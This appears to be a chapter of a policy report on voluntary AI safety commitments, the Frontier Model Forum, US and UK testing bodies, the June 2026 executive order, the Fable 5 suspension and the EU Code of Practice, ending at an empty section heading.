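On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies each made the same eight promises to the White House. One was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum. A second set of promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the same month Amazon and Meta joined the Forum.

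### The White House commitments

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each promised to:

1. test its models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming, using both its own staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
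3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fall short and how it tested them;
7. give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

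Some of these commitments are much easier to break than others. It is easy to tell whether a company pays people who report flaws. But the seventh commitment includes a general promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to have kept.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House changed the scope for them to models more powerful than the company's own best. Several of these companies were far behind the frontier and would otherwise have promised very little. Apple signed in July 2024.

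The text contains no penalties or deadlines and makes nobody responsible for checking compliance. The Biden administration presented it as a first step toward binding law, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". An executive order followed in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the rescission did not undo the promises.

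### Promising a government and promising a rival

Each of the seven companies made its promises to the US government, not to the other companies, and could reinterpret or drop them without asking the others. If Google had stopped red-teaming, neither Microsoft nor the government would have had a contract to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a safety promise might count as deception, but the commitments do not mention this.

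The arrangement was also legally safer for the companies, because a promise to an official is not obviously an agreement with competitors. Some risk remained. The Supreme Court had inferred an agreement in *Interstate Circuit* because rivals knowingly accepted a common proposal, and it had held in *Socony-Vacuum* that official encouragement was no defence. But promises to test products and publish the results do not raise prices or limit output, so a plaintiff would have had little basis for a claim.

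In the game from the first section, a rival's public promise to be careful helps a firm that would be careful if it could count on the rival to do the same. But breaking the promise brings little penalty beyond embarrassment, so the promise can do little when a firm is better off hurrying whatever its rival does.

The promise to establish or join a forum is the only one a company cannot keep by itself. Companies that meet to adopt a shared standard are making an agreement with their competitors, which is subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The White House could ask companies to cooperate in this way but could not exempt them from the law.

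### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum. A week after the announcement, Campus Technology (2023) reported that the Forum was looking for more members that developed and deployed frontier models and would share research. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify good practice and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information with one another.

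The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which exempts business leagues, including most trade associations, from federal income tax. A business league has to serve the common interests of a line of business, while a charity under section 501(c)(3) has to serve a public purpose. Business leagues can also lobby without the limits that apply to charities, although the Forum states that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. Its tax status does not protect it from competition law, under which the engineers' society in *Hydrolevel* was held liable even though it was also a non-profit.

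Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Forum. A board of representatives from the member companies oversees him, and the members' fees fund the Forum. The Forum's *Our purpose*, from the founding period, promised an advisory board of outsiders from a diversity of backgrounds, and the September 2024 version of its *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board. By September 2026, *Our mission* described only the director and the members' board. An advisory board could not have outvoted the members, whereas the public governors on FINRA's board can outvote the industry governors.

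To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership*. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a safety review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and other activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

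The Forum defines a frontier model as one that scores higher on standard benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities than every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify if its newest model narrowly beats the best model of a year ago.

These conditions are modest. An applicant must have a process that could delay a release, but it does not have to promise that any particular test result will cause a delay. The published terms also contain no procedure for disciplining or expelling a member that stops meeting them. Even if the Forum's bylaws allow expulsion, the threat would be weak, because a frontier developer can sell its products without being a member. For the same reason, an expulsion would probably carry little antitrust risk under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*.

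The Forum has also paid for research outside its member companies. In October 2023, the Forum and several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the money at first. The Forum still listed the Fund among its initiatives in March 2026. Ten million dollars is very little for the member companies, and a grant gives researchers no say in what the members do with the resulting tests.

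### The Seoul commitments

At the summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced new promises from a wider group of signatories. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16: all six companies now in the Forum, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, xAI, two South Korean companies (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two organisations from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and Zhipu of China. By 7 February 2025, when the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated, Magic, Nvidia and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also signed, bringing the total to 20.

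The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on severe risks. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without precautions, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

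The Seoul commitments include a promise to pause, but each company makes it only about its own models. The company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and judges whether the precautions are good enough. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". In the scheme by Alaga and Schuett described earlier, a failed test at one developer also stops similar work at the others, whereas under the Seoul commitments rivals can continue when one company stops. Because rivals can continue, the promise is far from an illegal limit on output, but keeping it puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

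The text contains no penalties and relies instead on public disclosure, with exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government. It may also change its approach if it tells the public and explains why.

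Meserole welcomed the commitments and looked forward to helping "turn the commitments into practice". The Forum then published technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks, so companies that had made their promises to governments separately worked out the methods partly together, through their own association.

### Who is outside the Forum

The Forum's 2026 paper on information sharing lists the same six members the Forum had in May 2024. All are American companies or, like Google DeepMind, belong to one.

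Elon Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments and has published a framework, but it is not a member of the Forum. It would very probably pass the capability test, so its absence may be due to its safety practices, the cost of membership or a lack of interest. Nvidia, Mistral and Cohere are not members either.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, although its published criteria do not mention nationality. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The Forum's requirement to publish safety guidelines would be an obstacle for any of these companies, and American security officials would probably object to a Chinese firm joining discussions of how to break into American models. Governments can get Chinese companies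 to sign a common text more easily than an American trade association can.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They used the wording of the commitments to divide the eight promises into 30 indicators, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent.

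*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks published under the Seoul commitments. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. Vague wording such as "may consider" earned less credit than a firm commitment. The median overall score was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best passages from all 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

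The two percentages in the table measure different things, so scores can be compared between companies within a column but not between columns.

| Company | White House promises kept, on public evidence | Seoul framework, quality of text | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Founder |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Founder |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Founder |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Founder |
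| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Since May 2024 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Since May 2024 |
| IBM | 53% | Signed, not scored | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | Did not sign | No |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | No |
| Inflection | 37% | Signed, no framework | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | Did not sign | No |
| Apple | 13% | Did not sign | No |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% | No |
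| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | No |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% | No |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% | No |
| Samsung | Did not sign | Signed, not scored | No |
| Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Did not sign | Signed, no framework | No |

The Forum's members take the first six places in the White House column, averaging 74 per cent against about 40 per cent for the other ten companies. The Forum chose its members partly for the habits that Wang and colleagues were scoring, such as publishing safety guidelines and supporting research, so their lead can't simply be credited to membership. Membership did help directly with an indicator on sharing information about risks, but one indicator is worth only about three percentage points. The members' lead is smaller on the Seoul frameworks, where they average 24 per cent against 14 per cent for the other six companies.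 G42, a non-member, scored higher than four members, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

Relying on public documents also limits what the White House scores can show. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it didn't disclose what it had done. This is a particular problem for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security. Other scores may be too high. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make any. The scores also have no baseline, so they can't show whether a company such as OpenAI would have done the same things without making the promises.

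The study by Stelling and colleagues has a different limitation, because they scored what companies wrote rather than what they did. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests), although xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in their study, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it counted more than the text of the frameworks.

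Publishing a framework was the one part of the Seoul promise that anyone could check with a search engine. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight out of 20, and the difference appears to be IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues leave off both of their lists. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was harsher when the deadline passed in February 2025. It found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

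Companies had also promised to explain publicly any change of approach. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks with each company's own account of what it had changed. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left about 30 per cent of the material changes out of their accounts. Including changes they mentioned only vaguely, the figure was 64 per cent overall, 70 per cent for weakenings and 52 per cent for strengthenings.

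Companies' practices vary a lot. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu's coding calls for some caution, because an AI system made the first pass and no second person independently checked his decisions. But much of the pattern he found would have to be wrong for companies to appear to have kept their Seoul promise well.

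The promise not to develop or deploy has also weakened. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published grades for nine companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Forum, had each diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. Mistral, which failed, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to inspect and adapt. The reviewers included several prominent advocates of stricter control, so the grades are open to argument, but the wording of the pause commitments is easier to check.

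Competition may explain part of this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. This makes sense for each company on its own, but it could lower standards across the industry, because one company's weak standard can excuse the next company's. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments made anyone responsible for preventing this.

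### Was the Forum a way to avoid regulation?

When the founders announced the Frontier Model Forum, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington called it an attempt to avoid regulation by asserting an ability to self-regulate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes voluntary commitments more broadly. It argues that the labs write the commitments, decide which risks count, choose the tests and revise the result on their own, and that no body exists to which they must justify their safety decisions. The Forum is not such a body, because its published membership terms don't require a company to defend a release to the other members or to the public.

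The Forum's policy of not lobbying addresses only part of the criticism. Its members still lobby individually, and an industry body can delay regulation without lobbying, by giving officials a reason to think that somebody is dealing with the problem. It is hard to establish whether the Forum had this effect. The White House described the companies' promises from the beginning as a step toward law, and it issued an executive order three months later. The order ended because the presidency changed hands, which had nothing to do with the Forum. Some supporters of the Seoul commitments also wanted legislation. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

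Defenders of the Forum could reply that in July 2023 no public body knew enough to do its work, and this was largely true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published general guidance on managing AI risk. The White House commitments cite that guidance but also describe the evaluation of model safety as an open scientific question. Most of the people working on that question were at the companies. Britain announced its public AI institute only in late October 2023, and the United States followed a few days later. Even in May 2024, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, said that government leaders lacked the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models.

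Public testers' lack of expertise can justify relying on an industry body for a while, but it is a poor reason to do so permanently, because testers can learn only if companies let them see the models. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

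## Government standards bodies as hosts, 2023 to August 2026

By May 2026 the American government's AI testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so the British institute's trouble getting access in early 2024 was no longer typical. But the testers could not stop a release, and when the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, officials elsewhere in the administration made the decision. The powers a host would need are spread across several kinds of public and semi-public bodies.

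| Body | Write guidance or standards | Test models | Bring firms together | Legal effect of its texts | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (US) | Yes | Through CAISI | Yes | Only where a law or contract refers to them | No |
| CAISI (US) | Helps NIST | If the developer agrees | Mostly one firm at a time | None | No |
| UK AISI | Yes, mainly on testing | If the developer agrees | Yes | None | No |
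| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Organises codes and drafts guidelines | Can demand access | Yes | The Commission can endorse a code or standard | The Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model |
| ISO and IEC (international) | Yes | No | Through national delegations | Only where a law or contract refers to them | No |
| CEN and CENELEC (European) | Yes | No | Through national delegations | Strong, once the Commission cites the standard | No |

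ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have national standards bodies as members, including China's. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it audits itself. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The standard includes no test for dangerous capabilities and sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

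A standard acquires legal force when a public authority attaches consequences to it. In the EU, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard is then presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Companies can choose not to follow it, but they must then prove compliance another way. American practice is looser. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially comply with a NIST profile on generative AI risks.

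### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. NIST added a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which grew from about 200 members to about 280. The consortium was far broader than the Frontier Model Forum, but it is hard to say what it achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

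In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and divided its work among six task groups. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one group will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies to finish. NIST accepts technically qualified applicants in the order they apply, which is reasonable for work on measurement methods but a poor way to choose who should hear about an unpatched flaw.

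The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security but promised that the center would keep AI systems secure. CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which has never joined the Forum.

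Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before and after release and does research with the developers. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as how reliably it refuses. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to submit a model, wait for the results or act on them. Within days, the Commerce Department's web page about the agreements had disappeared, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

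For the second kind of agreement, testing one another's models, this arrangement has an advantage over the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only released models. CAISI can test both companies' unreleased models without showing either company the other's work. Each developer signs only with the government, so the rivals don't need to agree on anything with each other.

CAISI has to do this with very little money, about $15 million for the year according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a loan spread over two years. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British one, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both comparisons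 imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The difference seems to show in the results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because developers choose what to put in these reports and CAISI may have given them classified findings. Transformer also credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so its main shortage is probably not skill.

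CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban cannot have been total, since the center's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

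On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

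### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials who had wanted little to do with AI regulation began to discuss testing models before release. Trump abandoned one draft order in May and signed another on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

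1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
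4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

All of this is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out using it as authority for mandatory licensing. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual cyber capabilities. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 because companies could fit the review into their normal release preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also expected the order to apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

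The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models for nearly two years, and names NIST's director only as someone to consult. The NSA was a sensible choice for a test built on secret knowledge of cyberattacks, but choosing it made the process much less open. The agencies finished on time, by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, that the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A smaller developer outside the process therefore can't tell whether its next model would be covered.

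Secrecy also weakens the assurance that the framework can give. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a firm needs reason to believe that its rivals will be careful too, but the order does not require the government to tell one developer whether another has submitted a model. A company that waits 30 days may therefore be waiting alone. If several companies agreed among themselves to wait, the order would not protect them from antitrust liability, because official approval gives no immunity unless a statute provides it.

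Some critics thought the order went too far. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom OpenAI hired later that month, saw it as preparation for a licensing regime and called the classified details "egregious", as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing those partners. Others thought the order left too much out. The analyst Dave Kasten found 30 days a reasonable compromise but noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government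 knew about it.

The same order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, which is closer to the first kind of agreement. AI companies and infrastructure operators would use it to voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. It would cover flaws that AI finds in other software, but not flaws in the models' own safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable 5

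The government intervened against Anthropic's Fable 5 before the new process was running. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* gives the fullest early account, some of it from other outlets' unnamed sources. The Commerce Department and CAISI reportedly tested the model before its release in June 2026 and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon got the model to disclose flaws in some software code. Amazon told Anthropic, and an independent security expert did not consider the findings serious. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised them with officials on a call that had already been scheduled. The White House referred Amazon to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the NSA became involved. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Fable went offline.

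A week later, outsiders could not tell whether Amazon had found a serious jailbreak, or any jailbreak at all. It was also unclear whether the government was worried about security, hostile to Anthropic, or both. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, relying on the news agency UPI, ties the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer later attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall was briefed on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it again days before it went offline, but this apparently had little effect on the outcome. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI had just as little influence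 when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The episode partly supports the case for a public host. The government got a model off the market quickly, which the Forum has no power to do and a contract between companies could hardly achieve without a lawsuit. That speed would have been valuable if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared. But officials acted without a published threshold, and the agency with the relevant test results had only a minor part in the discussion. A developer could not have worked out from the news in June how to avoid the same treatment.

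It may also have made companies more reluctant to share information. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models, reported a possible flaw to Anthropic, as safety agreements are meant to encourage. The matter then reached the White House and ended with export controls. A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's model now has to consider that telling officials could shut the rival down, and a lab that finds one in its own model has even more reason not to report it. However, no one has yet shown that companies have become more secretive since June.

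Afterwards, Anthropic and the White House began to develop shared benchmarks for judging jailbreaks. According to a Politico report that Transformer quotes, these would measure how far an attacker got past the safeguards, what capabilities this exposed and what practical harm could follow. Every developer could use the benchmarks, but they would have been more useful before the suspension.

### The EU Code of Practice

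The EU has gone furthest in getting competing developers to accept one safety text. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 such models from 12 developers by June 2025. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to a code of practice and, eventually, to harmonised standards.

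The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the Code on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and held separate workshops with the model developers. Some campaigners thought these workshops gave the companies too much influence. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August.

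The transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. These developers have to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They also have to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents, within two days in the most urgent cases. Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

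That last promise closely resembles the one companies made in Seoul in 2024, but now a regulator receives the framework and can ask why the company set its limits where it did. *Silent Revision* found that companies had weakened their frameworks in many ways that they left out of their public accounts of the changes. A company that has to send each new version to the AI Office will find it harder to do this unnoticed.

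About 25 companies signed the whole Code in its first weeks, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Five of the Forum's six members therefore accepted the same detailed safety text, which the Forum's membership terms do not require.

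A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but does not get the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should mean fewer requests for information, and it has to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which has not signed, is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance by other means.

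The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model on the European market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

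The process also kept the companies' legal risk fairly low. They commented on the text but had no vote, and the Commission had the final say. Each company then made its commitments to the Commission, not to its rivals. The same method would be harder to use for a coordinated pause. The Commission can restrict one company's dangerous model, but the Code does not then oblige other developers to stop similar work.

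### How long a common text takes

| Text | Start | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June 2026 executive order | 2 June 2026 | Complete by 1 August 2026, unpublished | 2 months |
| NIST profile on generative AI risks | Executive order of 30 October 2023 | 26 July 2024 | 9 months |
| EU Code of Practice | First meeting, 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 9 months |
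| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | 26 January 2023 | 18 months |
| European standards on the cybersecurity of radio equipment | Commission request, August 2022 | August 2024, with legal effect from January 2025 | 24 months, then 5 more |
| European standards for high-risk AI systems | Commission request, May 2023 | First draft open for public comment, October 2025 | 29 months to the first draft |

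The differences depend mostly on how many people have to agree. Officials wrote the American framework and showed a draft to a few companies. NIST consults widely but decides on its own text, and the experts who wrote the Code could overrule participants' objections. CEN and CENELEC seek consensus among national delegations, then put the draft to public comment and a vote. Their standards for high-risk AI missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Those standards are separate from the Code, and the Commission's 2023 request for them did not cover general-purpose models.

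The Code was also late, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks. But industry was no quicker. In Seoul the companies gave themselves almost nine months to write their own frameworks, and several missed the deadline even though none needed anyone else's consent. This suggests that the formal consensus procedure caused more of the delay than government involvement did.

### Arguments for and against a public host

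A government agency doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial reason to approve a weak test or keep out a new competitor, but it can have political reasons. Burns's removal and the suspension of Fable 5 both involved a company that the administration was quarrelling with. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the ties would bring the center more money and attention. Publishing results would make interference easier to notice. The Associated Press contrasts CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and makes its data public.

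Governments also hold secret information that companies may not lawfully obtain for themselves, and without it a developer can't properly test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, and in August 2025 it said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. This division of labour, in which the government supplies the knowledge and the industry body can spread the method, would also suit biological and cyber risks.

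Agencies have more freedom than the companies they convene. They can bring rivals together, set the agenda and keep discussion away from prices and launch dates. The companies are legally safest when each makes its commitments to the agency, as with CAISI's testing agreements and the EU Code.

Political reversal is a greater risk in the United States than in the EU. No statute sets CAISSI's duties, so the Trump administration was able to rename it twice and redirect its work without asking Congress. Bills to establish it in law were still pending. Changing the EU's powers would require the European Parliament and the member states to amend a regulation. Like CAISSI, UK AISI has no statutory powers, but it has had steadier support. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.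 According to Transformer, these connections give it more influence than CAISI has, although neither can compel a company to do anything.

More money would not fix the limits of these bodies' national reach. UK AISI depends on American companies for access to their models, and it is unclear whether the US government will continue to allow this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CAISSI's official duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Officials in Brussels or Beijing would be unlikely to accept such an agency as an impartial host. The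 Commission can reach any company that sells in Europe, but a developer can train a model elsewhere and keep it off the European market. Of the bodies compared here, only ISO and IEC have Chinese members, but they cannot test models or make anyone follow their standards.

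## What the Forum has done with its information-sharing agreement, 2025 and 2026

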